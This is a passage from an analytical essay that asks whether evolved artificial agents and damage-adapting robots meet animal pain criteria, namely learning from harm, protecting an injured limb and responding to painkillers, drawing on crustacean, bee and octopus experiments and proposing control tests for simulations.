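Criterion 7 requires an agent to learn from harm, either by associating it with something neutral or by finding out how to avoid it. Fleeing an attacker, or weighing the danger against a meal, is not enough, because an agent can do both without behaving differently the next time. Several kinds of evolved agent learn during their lifetimes, but in the experiments they learned about things such as food, landmarks and trails, and never about an injury they could sense.

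### Shore crabs and the two shelters

In *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning*, Magee and Elwood (2013) placed shore crabs one at a time in a brightly lit tank with a dark shelter at each end. Shore crabs avoid bright light, so on the first trial every crab went into a shelter. A crab that entered one of the shelters received a 10-volt shock through wires on its legs every five seconds until it left or two minutes had passed. The experimenters decided at random whether a crab's first choice would be the shelter with shocks or the safe one, then gave the crab nine more trials.

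A shock in the first trial had no detectable effect on the second, when most crabs went back to the same shelter. In the third trial, and in four of the next five, crabs that had just received shocks were more likely to switch shelters than crabs that had not. Most of them ended up using the safe shelter. In a final test without shocks, the experimenters turned some crabs to face the other way, and these typically walked to the dangerous end because they had learned to go left or right rather than to recognise the striped card above each shelter.

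Sensitisation can't explain this, because it would make a crab wary of both shelters rather than make it prefer one. There was some general wariness, as crabs shocked in the tenth trial were more likely to refuse both shelters in the last test. Magee and Elwood contrast their result with older experiments on another species, in which crabs shocked in a lit compartment were slower to enter it again. Those crabs may have just been walking less.

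According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, pain should draw attention to whatever accompanies it, so learning that takes many trials is a reason to suspect that pain isn't involved. Marbled crayfish learned faster than the shore crabs did. In a maze experiment described in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, one shock was enough to reverse their preference for blue light over white, and three shocks produced avoidance that lasted 48 hours. Keeping the crayfish cold afterwards, or giving them drugs that block protein synthesis, prevented the long-term avoidance.

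The design of the test matters, though. Magee and Elwood (2016), in *No discrimination shock avoidance with sequential presentation of stimuli*, let shore crabs visit the two shelters alternately instead of choosing between them. The crabs never learned to avoid the dangerous one, but as the trials went on, more of them left it, and they left sooner. An agent that fails one version of the test may therefore pass another.

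Success also requires little memory. A crab could do well by remembering only its last choice and the outcome, and repeating that choice unless it led to a shock. In the 2013 experiment, crabs shocked in both of the first two trials were no more likely to switch than crabs shocked only in the second.

### Controls for a simulated agent

Unlike a crab researcher, a tester who works with software can give the same individual two different histories by copying a newborn agent and training each copy differently.

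| Control | What the tester does | What it separates from learning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | Shows the cue to a copy that has never met it | Avoidance inherited from ancestors |
| Unpaired stimuli | Gives the same number of cues and injuries, at unrelated times | Sensitisation, and any general speeding up or slowing down |
| Reversal | Trains the agent with two cues, then swaps which one precedes injury | A preference that was fixed early and can't change |
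| Delay | Leaves a gap between the end of the cue and the injury | A response to simple overlap |

For Polyworld, the cue could be a patch of blue in the agent's visual inputs and the injury a sudden drop in health-energy. Red would be a poor choice because attackers are red, so agents may already avoid it. After training, the tester shows the blue patch alone and compares the agent's speed with the unpaired copy's. If both speed up equally, the training has sensitised them without teaching them to link blue with injury.

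The timing of the unpaired stimuli should be random. If the cue and the injury never coincided, an animal could learn that the cue means safety. Random timing makes injury equally likely with or without the cue, so the contingency between them, which is the difference between those two chances, is zero.

The tester should also train a copy whose weights can't change, to check whether the memory depends on changes to the weights. This is roughly equivalent to giving a crayfish a drug that blocks protein formation. Existing records are of limited use because Williams mostly analysed each network as it was when the agent died. By then, the weights reflected both the agent's starting state and a lifetime of changes.

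### The Hebbian rule in Polyworld

The simple Hebbian rule described earlier multiplies the activities of two connected neurons. Yaeger used a version that first subtracts 0.5 from each:

*s*ᵢⱼ(next step) = *s*ᵢⱼ + *η* × [*a*ᵢ(next step) − 0.5] × [*a*ⱼ − 0.5]

As before, *s*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and *a* is a neuron's activity. The rule uses the receiving neuron's activity one step later, once the signal has arrived. The learning rate *η* is typically between 0 and 0.2. The genes set it separately for each pathway, so selection can leave one pathway fixed and let another learn.

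With a learning rate of 0.1 and activities of 0.9 and 0.8, the connection gains 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012. If one neuron is at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, it loses 0.016. If both are nearly silent, at 0.1, both brackets are −0.4 and their product is positive, so the connection gains 0.016, which is more than it gained when both neurons were active.

Nothing in the rule's formula represents harm. A bite and a meal change a connection in the same way if they produce the same activity in the two neurons it joins. The rule can still produce conditioning if a damage signal already drives escape, because the signal then activates the escape neuron at the right moment.

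The speed neuron from the first example of flight has a weight of 3 from the damage signal and a bias of −1. It could learn to respond to red if it also had a connection, initially of strength 0, from a neuron that is fully active when red is in view. A Polyworld agent would first have to evolve a damage signal, such as the bite detector described earlier. At first, red alone leaves the agent's speed at 0.27. When an attacker in view causes damage of 0.8, the speed rises to 0.80 and the connection from red gains 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.015 per step. The gains grow as the connection strengthens, so the connection reaches 1 after about 55 such steps. Red alone then raises the speed to *f*(1 − 1) = 0.50, a response the agent didn't have at birth.

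The agent may be unable to lose its learned response to red. Seeing red without a bite weakens the connection only while its strength is below 1, because red alone then leaves the speed below 0.5. Above 1, red alone pushes the speed above 0.5, and each harmless sighting strengthens the connection. In animals, a learned fear normally fades when the cue keeps appearing without the harm, but here the response would grow stronger. The decay that Williams describes in later versions would not help much, since it affects only connections above half the maximum strength. With the maximum of 8 used in the Legacy runs, decay would begin above 4, and at 4 red alone already produces a speed of 0.95.

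The crabs' way of learning would be even harder for the agents. The crabs learned from the result of an action, so the shock had to make that action less likely. But if an agent turns left into an attacker, its learning rule strengthens the excitatory connections that just made it turn left. Neuromodulated learning rules avoid this problem because another signal can reverse the direction of the change.

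### Coincidence without contingency

The strengthening of silent pairs has a more serious consequence. Suppose that in 100 steps an agent sees red in 10 and an attacker bites it in 10. For simplicity, let the red neuron be at 0.9 when red is in view, the escape neuron be at 0.9 during a bite, and each be at 0.1 the rest of the time. The connection then gains 0.016 in each step when both events or neither occurs, and loses 0.016 when only one does.

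| The agent's experience | Both | Only one | Neither | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and bites always coincide | 10 | 0 | 90 | +1.60 |
| Red and bites are unrelated | 1 | 18 | 81 | +1.02 |
| Red and bites never coincide | 0 | 20 | 80 | +0.96 |
| No red and no bites | 0 | 0 | 100 | +1.60 |

The connection grows in every case, and it grows as much in an agent that has lived in peace as in one that has met red only with bites. A little algebra shows why. On average, the change per step is

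*η* × [covariance of the two activities + (mean of *a*ᵢ − 0.5) × (mean of *a*ⱼ − 0.5)]

Only the covariance depends on whether red predicts a bite. The other term depends on how active each neuron usually is, and it is positive when both neurons are usually quiet. Attacks are brief and most of an agent's life is uneventful, so this term could easily be larger than the covariance. In the first row of the table, it accounts for 64% of the growth.

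Polyworld has features that could offset this. A neuron's bias can also change through learning, and it falls when the neuron is quiet, which makes the neuron harder to excite. Selection can reduce the learning rate of a troublesome pathway to zero. But a tester who trained an agent by pairing red with bites, and then saw it run from red, would have no evidence of associative learning without comparing it to a copy that received red and bites unpaired.

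*Pavlov Learning Machines* (2022) formally proves that a model of classical conditioning develops, after a long time, connections with a Hebb-like form. Inferring that Polyworld's agents can be conditioned because they have Hebbian connections would require the reverse, a guarantee that such connections produce conditioning. The table shows that Polyworld's particular rule doesn't provide one.

### Yaeger's proposed experiment

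In 1994, Yaeger hoped to someday put a capable Polyworld agent in a maze and run classical conditioning experiments on it. Harry Klopf had reproduced more than 15 conditioning phenomena in a single simulated neuron, which Yaeger took as a strong sign that Polyworld's agents could show them too.

Klopf's neuron, however, used a different rule, differential Hebbian learning, which links a change in the input to a later change in the output. If two neurons stay silent, their connection stays the same. The rule can also cover a gap of several steps between a cue and its outcome, whereas Polyworld's rule compares activities only one step apart. Klopf's success is therefore weak evidence about Polyworld, although it suggests a good modification. Yaeger proposed putting a range of learning rules in the genes and letting selection determine which are used.

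No one appears to have published a conditioning experiment on Polyworld agents since. Later studies kept the Hebbian connections but examined other aspects of the agents. *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) examined how they spread out over food patches, and *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* measured the complexity of their neural networks. Williams reviewed the earlier Polyworld research in 2019 and described work on foraging, work on tracking a moving food patch and a good deal of work on complexity, but no test of learning.

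Ordinary Polyworld runs may not favour learning from harm. An attacker is red in every generation, so an inherited tendency to avoid red works from birth, without learning. Learning would have an advantage if the colour that signals danger varied between lifetimes but stayed the same within each one. A tester could arrange this by giving each agent its own colour of poison.

### Learning with fixed connections

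An agent can also learn without changing any connection, if its network has a loop that holds activity. Three neurons are enough for a simple case. Let *r* be 1 when red is in view and *d* be 1 during a bite, and let both be 0 otherwise:

- Coincidence neuron: *A* = *f*(8*r* + 8*d* − 12)
- Memory neuron: *B* = *f*(8*B*(previous step) + 6*A* − 4)
- Escape neuron: *C* = *f*(4*B* + 4*r* − 6)

The memory neuron excites itself and has two stable levels, about 0.02 and 0.98. It starts at the low level, where red raises the escape neuron only to 0.13. Red alone or a bite alone leaves the coincidence neuron at 0.02, which is too low to shift the memory neuron. When red and a bite occur together, the coincidence neuron rises to 0.98 and raises the memory neuron to 0.89. The memory neuron's self-excitation then brings it to its high level and keeps it there. From then on, red alone raises the escape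 neuron to 0.87.

This network learns from one bite and would pass the test with unpaired stimuli. It would fail the reversal test because nothing can switch the memory off, and the delay test because it learns only when red and the bite overlap. A neuron whose activity faded slowly after red disappeared would bridge a short delay, and an inhibitory signal could reset the memory.

In two studies, artificial evolution produced networks that learned without changing the strength of any connection. In 1994, Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer evolved continuous-time recurrent networks to generate and learn short sequences of bits. Blynel, in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, extended the approach to simulated robots that had to acquire and retain knowledge as they moved around mazes.

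Where the memory is may not matter to criterion 7, which concerns a change in an individual's behaviour that results from pairing. The three neurons produce such a change. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, point out that researchers have traditionally defined associative learning by what the animal does and not by the mechanism. The line between changing connections and ongoing activity isn't sharp either. *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* (2003) refers to networks whose connections never settle, so that weight changes become part of the ongoing activity. Blynel and Floreano, in *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, compared networks with fixed and changing connections on two learning tasks. The two types performed about equally well, though the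 changing connections had an advantage under some sensory conditions.

It would be odd, then, to fail an agent because it stores its memory in the activity of its neurons rather than in changed connections. But where a memory is stored affects how long it lasts. Resetting all the neurons to their starting activity would erase the three-neuron memory but leave a changed connection intact. The crayfish that avoided blue light for 48 hours probably stored their memory in changed connections, given the effect of the protein-blocking drugs.

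### Agents that evolved to learn

Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller evolved associative learning in 1991, in simulated creatures that chose whether to eat what they found. Each creature had simple vision and an innate sense of smell. Smell distinguished food from poison imperfectly, and Yaeger notes that its accuracy could vary. Colour was a reliable guide, but the colour of food differed from one lifetime to another, so each creature had to learn it. Learning evolved fastest when smell was moderately accurate. Creatures with very accurate smell gained little by learning colours, while very poor smell gave them little information from which to learn the colour of food.

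A creature learned to connect colour with eating because a sweet smell had already made it eat. The damage done by the poison affected how many offspring it had, but its network received no signal of that damage, so the creature was not learning from harm.

Most of the later experiments involved no harm. Dario Floreano and Joseba Urzelai (2000) evolved a learning rule for each connection instead of its weight. Their robots started with random weights, which the rules adjusted while the robots switched on a light and drove to it. In *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour* (2003), Tuci, Quinn and Harvey evolved robots that had fixed connections but still learned how a light related to the location of a goal. They needed neither the hand-designed modules nor the external signal of success that Yamauchi and Beer had used for some of their learning tasks. In Izquierdo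 and Harvey's *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent* (2007), agents searched for food, learned which of two temperatures went with it, and could relearn if this changed.

| Study | What the agents learned | Did they sense an injury? | Where the memory was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and Miller, 1991 | Which colour marks food | No; poison only reduced their offspring | Connections |
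| Yamauchi and Beer, 1994 | Short sequences of bits | No | Activity |
| Floreano and Urzelai, 2000 | How to carry out a light-switching task | No | Connections |
| Tuci and colleagues | How a light relates to a goal | No | Activity |
| Izquierdo and Harvey | Which of two temperatures goes with food | No | Activity |
| Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, 2007 | Which smell goes with edible food | No | Activity |
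| Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer, 2008 | Which temperature, from a continuous range, goes with food | No | Activity |
| Pontes and colleagues | Which symbol means left and which means right | No; mistakes only lowered their score | Stored numbers |

A network can also show conditioning because someone designed it to. *Development and Evolution of Neural Networks in an Artificial Chemistry* presents an example genome whose network learns, like Pavlov's dogs, to respond to a bell that has been paired with food. The response fades if the bell keeps ringing without food, so this network does better on that point than the Hebbian agent above. The example shows that a genome can encode conditioning, but not that selection would produce such a genome.

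### How often learning evolves

Pontes and colleagues measured how often learning evolves from nothing. Their organisms were small computer programs that had no neural networks and had to follow a winding trail of nutrients on a grid. Some cells on the trail contained a number that meant "turn left" and others a number that meant "turn right". The simulation drew both numbers at random for each organism, so none could inherit their meaning. An organism's score rose with each new cell of trail it visited and fell with each step off the trail, and a higher score let its offspring reproduce faster.

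In one experiment, the two numbers swapped meanings near the end of the trail. Of 900 runs, 18 produced organisms capable of some reversal learning, and in 10 of those runs the organisms could handle any number of swaps. A successful organism stepped off the trail, stepped back, turned the other way and remembered the number it had got wrong. It then made no more mistakes until the meanings changed.

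Learning was rare because a simpler strategy did nearly as well. Many organisms evolved to try one direction at every turn and correct themselves if it was wrong, without remembering anything. They scored 78–84% of the maximum, against 95–97% for those that could relearn. Learning could also evolve from this self-correcting reflex. In one lineage, a single mutation made the organism store the current number after each correction, and the score rose from 81% to 98% in one generation. Learning in Polyworld's Hebbian agent also depends on an existing reflex, since the agent can learn to flee red only if it already flees bites.

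Pontes and colleagues interpret the recoil from an empty cell as part of an evolved value system, in which the organism "negatively values the experience". Any agent that learns needs something that plays this role. *Learning and evolution* observes that sensor readings during a lifetime show only very indirectly how well an agent is doing, so evolution has to determine which readings the agent should treat as bad. But an empty cell doesn't injure the organism or bring it closer to death, so it isn't harmful by the definition of damage used here. The quoted phrase also describes the organism's behavior, which a reflex could produce.

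This experiment also weakens the case for reversal learning as one of the stricter controls. Researchers often treat reversal as more demanding than initial learning, but for these organisms it was no harder or slower. When the experimenters cut the organisms' memory from 26 numbers to two, relearning evolved about as often as before. In software, success at reversal may therefore show little more than that the agent can overwrite a stored number.

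The verdict on criterion 7 is "untested" for Polyworld's agents, including those from the modern runs in which connections stop changing at birth, because their networks contain loops. Framsticks creatures with touch sensors and looped networks are also untested. The verdict is "shown absent" for the grid-world agents of Bejjani and colleagues, which have no memory, and for Adamatzky's two swimmers, which have no sensor for harm. The criterion is undefined for the robots that learned about lights and goals, because nothing can damage them. Izquierdo and Harvey's agents would probably be the easiest to adapt. A tester could replace the food with an injury, evolve the agents again, and see whether they learned to avoid the temperature paired with the injury.

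### Unlimited associative learning

The neuroscientist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka have proposed a much stricter standard. They argue that a capacity they call unlimited associative learning marks the evolutionary transition to minimal consciousness. An animal with this capacity can learn about an open-ended range of new stimuli and actions, and can build on what it has already learned. In their view, the brain systems it requires are together enough for basic experience. An animal without it might still be conscious, so only passing the test is informative. In 2021, Ginsburg, Jablonka and Zohar Bronfman applied the standard to robots.

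One requirement is to learn about combinations of stimuli. An animal might have to learn that a red light or a blue light alone precedes a shock, but the two together do not. A single neuron that sums weighted inputs can't learn this, because if each light alone is enough to activate it, both together will activate it more strongly. None of the evolved agents in the table had to learn about combinations like this.

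The stimuli must also be new. The organisms in Pontes and colleagues' study met this requirement only weakly. Their symbols could be any numbers from 1 to 100, but they always encountered one symbol at a time, and it always signaled a turn. Most of the other agents chose between the same two possibilities as all their ancestors had.

Second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a new cue by seeing it with one it has already learned, might be easier. Once red makes the Hebbian agent flee, showing a blue patch beside red will activate the blue input at the same time as the escape neuron, so the connection between them will also strengthen. The agent could then learn to flee blue without ever seeing it during a bite. A tester would still have to compare the agent with a copy that saw blue and red separately, since the blue connection could strengthen from quiet periods alone.

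The learning must also bridge a gap in time, which Polyworld's rule can't do unless activity elsewhere in the network outlasts the cue.

Revaluation is probably the kind of learning these agents are furthest from showing. A rat that has learned to press a lever for a certain food will press less after that food has made it ill, even if illness has never followed a lever press, so it must have connected the lever with that particular food. The Hebbian agent has only a connection from red to running, and the three-neuron network has only a memory that red and a bite once coincided. If bites became harmless, both agents would still flee red, because neither network represents what the agent is fleeing from.

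## Testing whether agents protect an injured part

Criterion 6 requires an animal to guard, tend or spare an injured part in a way that depends on where the injury is. A crab may meet it by rubbing whichever claw an experimenter has injected with an irritant. Even complex escape behaviour does not count, because it protects the whole body equally.

### Prawns and a treated antenna

According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the first experiment on possible pain in crabs, prawns and their relatives appeared in 2008. Stuart Barr, Robert Elwood and colleagues treated one antenna on each of 144 glass prawns. Elwood (2021) describes the two stages of treatment in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*. The team first brushed the antenna with seawater or benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, and watched the prawn for five minutes. They then brushed the same antenna with acetic acid,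 caustic soda or seawater, or pinched it with forceps, and watched for another five minutes.

After one antenna was treated with acid or caustic soda, the prawns repeatedly groomed it by pulling it through the small pincers on their front legs, and rubbed it against the side of the tank. They did much less of this with the other antenna. All the groups swam roughly the same amount, so general agitation doesn't explain the grooming. Applying the anaesthetic benzocaine beforehand reduced both behaviours, although the benzocaine also triggered grooming when it was first applied.

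But a prawn might clean a chemical off its antenna as it would dirt. Lynne Sneddon, who studies pain in fish, raised this objection at the time, and Tomasik (2009) noticed a result that fits it. A pinch leaves nothing to clean off, and benzocaine did not significantly reduce rubbing after one, so the drug may only have blocked a signal that the antenna was dirty. This evidence is weak, because the team pinched only 36 prawns and benzocaine may block chemical receptors but not pressure receptors.

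Puri and Faulkes (2010), in *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, tried to repeat the result with crayfish, white shrimp and grass shrimp, using 17 to 24 animals in each experiment. They used hydrochloric acid instead of acetic acid, and much stronger solutions on the crayfish and white shrimp. None of the animals groomed the treated antenna. They also recorded from crayfish antennae and found no neurons that responded reliably to the acid or the caustic soda.

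Barr and Elwood (2024) responded in *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* with an experiment they had run in 2006 and 2007 on the original species, the glass prawn. They brushed caustic soda onto one eyestalk, and the prawns picked at that eyestalk far more than at the other. This result makes the original finding more credible for glass prawns, but it comes from the same laboratory and doesn't explain why three other species did nothing. Before the paper appeared, the LSE team had medium confidence that this group of shrimps and prawns meets criterion 6.

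### Bumblebees and a hot probe

In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues touched one antenna of 30 bees with a probe heated to 65 °C. They touched 28 other bees with an unheated probe and left 24 untouched. The table gives the average time the bees spent grooming in the first two minutes.

| Treatment | Touched antenna | Other antenna |
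|---|---|---|
| Hot probe | 6.65 s | 0.75 s |
| Unheated probe | 1.19 s | 0.55 s |
| No touch | – | 0.57 s (average of both antennae) |

Over the full 25 minutes, the bees groomed the touched antenna more whether or not the probe had been hot. The response to harmful heat appeared only in the first two minutes, so anyone who looked only at the 25-minute totals would have missed it.

Bees also groom where something harmless has touched them. In *To be on the safe site*, 80% of bumblebees with pollen on their heads groomed their heads, and very few groomed anywhere else. *Colony defence in bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)* reports that they also groom more after a general disturbance to the nest. The unheated probe controls for grooming caused by harmless contact, and the untouched bees control for grooming caused by general disturbance.

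A reflex is harder to rule out. In some old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords moved a leg roughly towards the irritated spot. Gibbons and colleagues reply that those movements were not aimed specifically at the site, and that the bee's response must involve its brain because signals from the antenna go straight there. But a person's blink reflex also runs through the brain, so the brain's involvement doesn't rule out a reflex. By the team's count, the result means bees and their relatives meet a fifth criterion, which is enough for "strong" evidence.

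### What location adds

A bee can groom its burnt antenna rather than the other one only if its nervous system distinguishes an injury on the left from one on the right. Testing only one part of the body isn't enough to show this. Shore crabs scratch at their mouths after researchers brush acid there, but the LSE team points out that this doesn't show the crabs could aim at another part of the body.

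The team's confidence is very high for true crabs because several studies had consistent results. In one, researchers injected formalin, an irritant, into one claw of each crab. The crabs rubbed the injected claw with the other claw, and over the next three minutes the other claw touched the ground about four times as often as the injected one. In another study, crabs that had a claw removed by hand touched the wound, and some held the remaining claw in front of it.

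An artificial network can easily distinguish an injury on the left from one on the right. Suppose each leg of a simulated crab has its own damage sensor, connected only to the muscle that lowers that leg, with a negative weight. The creature will lift whichever leg is injured, even though its network is just a set of separate reflexes, one per leg.

Tending a wound with another limb is more demanding, because that limb has to reach wherever the wound is at that moment. Barr and Elwood saw prawns use two claws at once on a treated eyestalk, bending the joints of each claw differently to reach it. A tester can change the wound's location by holding the injured limb in an unusual position. An agent that represents where the wound is should adjust its reach, while one that has only a stored movement for each sensor will miss.

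### Bodies without parts

A Polyworld agent can flee an attacker or fight back, and both responses can vary with the situation. But neither can protect one part of the body more than another, because the body has no separate parts. The agent also has no vulnerable side to turn away, because a bite from behind does the same damage as one from the front.

Criterion 6 is therefore undefined for Polyworld agents rather than "shown absent", which would suggest that they could have guarded an injured part and didn't. It is also undefined for the grid-world agents, whose health is a single number, and for Acerbi and Parisi's agents, which stopped moving altogether when injured. Resting the whole body is a sensible response to injury, but a single damage signal can't indicate which part to rest.

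### Sticks that break

Framsticks creatures have parts, but it is unclear whether a part can be injured without being lost. Their bodies can break apart, but neither Komosinski and Ulatowski nor the Framsticks gallery describes a damaged stick that stays attached. If sticks only break off, the creature has no injured limb to avoid using, though it could still guard the stump.

A tester could add partial damage without changing the simulator, because scripts can alter the properties of a creature's components while it is alive. For example, after a hard knock, a script could lower one stick's durability, then gradually restore the durability if the stick carried little weight. A scripted receptor on that stick would signal the damage to the network.

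Even without these additions, a creature with touch receptors on several sticks could respond to threatened damage by drawing back a stick under heavy pressure, or by using another limb to push away the object pressing on it. No one appears to have published a test for this, so the verdict for such creatures is "untested". The verdict for Adamatzky's two swimmers is "shown absent", because balance is their only sense.

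### Two robots that recover from broken legs

The best-known experiments on injured robots are about getting them moving again. *Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints, each with an angle sensor, and two tilt sensors, but no damage sensor.

The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its program then generated 15 models of the body, each a simulated arrangement of limbs that might explain the tilt. Next it searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. If one model had a short left leg and another a short right leg, for example, the robot could rule one out with a movement that would tip them in opposite directions. After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate model to plan a way of walking.

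The robot inferred the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that chose their movements at random. The team then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. The robot's estimate of the remaining length was off by 2.2 cm on average, while the random versions' estimates were off by 5.6 and 4.6 cm. With the corrected model of its body, the robot found a new gait and moved forward again.

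Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) took a different approach with a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. Before the robot was damaged, an algorithm simulated millions of behaviours and stored about 13,000 gaits in a map with the predicted speed of each. The gaits differed in how much they used each leg. When its speed drops, the robot tries the most promising gait in the map, measures the result, and revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the predicted speeds of other gaits that rely on that leg also fall.

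The team shortened one of the robot's legs, cut power to it, removed it, or removed two legs. The damage slowed a standard gait from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. After about a minute, and typically eight trials, the robot walked at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage. It never had to identify the broken leg. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), methods based on such maps assume that a robot can recover without a diagnosis.

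Neither robot is an evolved agent with a neural controller. Bongard's team programmed their robot's cycle of modelling and testing, and its body models were explicit physical simulations, not neural networks. An evolutionary search produced the six-legged robot's map of gaits, but engineers wrote the rule for choosing a gait after an injury.

### Detecting, compensating and protecting

These recoveries are easy to over-interpret. Defense One's *Building An Unkillable Robot* (2015) reports that one scientist described the 2006 robot's limp as a form of consciousness. Cully and colleagues compare their robot with an injured animal learning which limp minimises pain, but their robot searched for the fastest limp.

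Detecting damage, compensating for it and protecting the damaged part are separate abilities, and an agent can have one without the others.

| | Locates the damage | Compensates for it | Protects the damaged part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot of Bongard and colleagues | Yes, by inferring a shorter leg | Yes, with a new gait | No |
| Robot of Cully and colleagues | No, it detects only lower speed | Yes, with a new gait | No |
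| Crab with an injected claw | Yes | Yes, by relying on the other claw | Yes, by rubbing and sparing the claw |
| Agents of Acerbi and Parisi | No, they have one signal for the whole body | No, they stop moving | No, they rest the whole body |

Compensating for a missing leg looks the same as protecting it, because the best gaits barely rely on that leg. The two behaviours differ when the injured leg still works. Suppose a robot can walk at 0.24 metres per second on a cracked leg, or at 0.20 if it keeps its weight off that leg. An animal protecting its leg would accept the slower gait, but Cully's method would favour the faster one even if the crack grew with every step, because it ranks gaits only by speed.

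Bongard told Scientific American that a robot on another planet couldn't make hundreds of thousands of trial movements because it "may damage itself further", so his team designed their robot to learn from very few. But the robot used 16 movements to model its body before the injury and 16 after it, so the small number reflected the engineers' caution rather than a response to being hurt. Both of these robots have been shown not to meet criterion 6, which remains undefined for the wheeled robots because nothing can damage them.

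### A limb-injury experiment

The simplest experiment that could meet the criterion needs an agent with several limbs, a damage sensor on each limb, and damage that worsens under load and heals with rest. An injured limb should also work normally until it fails. Sparing it then slows the agent immediately, so compensation for a weakened limb can't explain the behaviour.

Suppose the agent has four legs, and at each step its network sets the load on each leg, *L*, between 0 and 1. Its speed is the average of the four loads. An injury sets one leg's damage, *D*, to 0.3, after which

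*D*(next step) = *D* + 0.02*L* − 0.01

The leg has healed when its damage reaches 0, and the agent loses it permanently when damage reaches 1. Under full load, damage grows by 0.01 per step and the agent loses the leg after 70 steps. With no load, the leg heals in 30 steps.

If an agent is injured with 400 steps left to live and ignores the injury, it covers 70 units on four legs and then 330 × 0.75 = 247.5 on three, for a total of 317.5. If it rests the leg, it covers 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 while the leg heals and then 370, for a total of 392.5. If greater distance means more food and more offspring, selection should favour resting the leg. But resting increases the total distance only if the agent has more than 100 steps left to live. An agent that can sense its age should therefore guard a wound when young and ignore the same wound near the end of its life. Checking for this change would be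 a good test of flexibility.

A simple reflex that takes load off an injured leg may not let it heal fully. Suppose each leg's load is *f*(4 − 20*D*), where *f* is the logistic curve and *D* is the leg's damage. A healthy leg carries a load of 0.98, and an injury of 0.3 cuts this to 0.12, so the leg starts to heal. But the load rises again as the damage falls. At *D* = 0.2 the load reaches 0.5, healing and wear cancel out, and the agent limps for the rest of its life. A larger weight on the damage signal lowers the remaining damage, but the leg still settles at half load unless the weight is extremely large. To heal fully, the agent needs something that keeps the leg at rest after the signal has weakened, such as a self-exciting neuron that switches off only when the damage is nearly gone.

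The experiment could run on Framsticks' fast elastic engine, unless the agent can also speed up healing by pressing on the wound with another limb.

### Controls for limb protection

After evolution, the tester injures each leg in turn on identical copies of the agent and records the load on all four legs. If the agent is protecting the injured leg, the load should drop most on that leg, whichever one it is. An equal drop on every leg means the agent is only slowing down. The crab study's measure, how often each limb touches the ground, would also work.

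| Control | What the tester does | What an agent that protects its limbs should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless contact | Presses on a leg, activating a touch sensor but causing no damage | Keep using the leg |
| Hidden injury | Injures a leg but holds its damage signal at 0 | Keep using the leg |
| False alarm | Sends a damage signal from a healthy leg | Spare the healthy leg |
| Useless rest | Evolves another population in which load has no effect on healing | Not evolve to spare injured legs |
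| New location | Injures a leg that was never injured during evolution | Spare that leg too |

The hidden injury matters most in a realistic physics simulator, where a weakened leg may bend and cause a limp even if the network doesn't respond. In the false alarm, the leg is undamaged, so any limp must come from the network.

To test an injury in a new location, the tester evolves the agents with injuries to only three of the four legs. The fourth leg's damage sensor always reads 0 during evolution, so selection can't shape the connections that carry its signal. If the agent relies on a separate reflex for each leg, it should have no reliable response when the fourth leg is injured. Some agents will spare the leg by luck, so the tester needs many independently evolved populations.

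This control fails if the genome describes one leg and the program copies that description four times, because the fourth leg then gets the reflex without evolving it separately. Each leg's connections therefore need their own genes.

Bongard's robot suggests how an agent could pass the test without a separate response for each leg. Its program tests the whole body, so its body model can represent a shortened leg in any position. If the engineers also made the robot avoid gaits that put weight on the damaged leg, it would probably spare any leg they broke. They would have designed that protection, however, and it is an open question whether selection would produce anything similar.

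It would be unfair to require agents to protect a leg that was never injured during their evolution, because no biologist can breed crabs whose ancestors never injured their left claws. The evidence for crabs includes reaching across the body to rub or shield a wound. A fair rule would count criterion 6 as met if an agent passes the first four controls and then either spares a leg that was never injured during evolution or tends a wound with another limb from positions it has not encountered before.

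## Testing for painkillers and internal modulators

Painkillers can help to show why an animal limps or tends a wound. An animal meets criterion 4 if a drug, or a chemical its own body makes, changes its response to harm as pain relief would. It meets criterion 8 if it seeks out such a drug when injured. No chemical acts on a simulated agent, so a tester first has to decide what would count as a painkiller in software.

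### An octopus and a local anaesthetic

In 2021, Birch and colleagues judged that octopuses met both criteria, based on a single experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook. Crook placed each pygmy octopus in a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other, and recorded which chamber it preferred. The next day, she injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of eight octopuses and confined each in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When they could choose again several hours later, they avoided that chamber. Seven octopuses injected with salt water instead did not change their preference.

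Crook injected other octopuses with acid or salt water, and they then spent 20 minutes in the chamber they had preferred. Next, Crook injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, at the same spot and moved them to the chamber they had liked less. The octopuses given acid came to prefer this second chamber, but those given salt water did not, so lidocaine doesn't seem to be attractive in itself.

The acid also made every octopus tend the wound with its beak for the full 20 minutes, stripping away a small patch of skin. Lidocaine stopped this, and in separate recordings it blocked nerve signals travelling from the arm towards the brain. According to *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, cuttlefish also groomed the injection site, more when the acid was stronger and much less after lidocaine.

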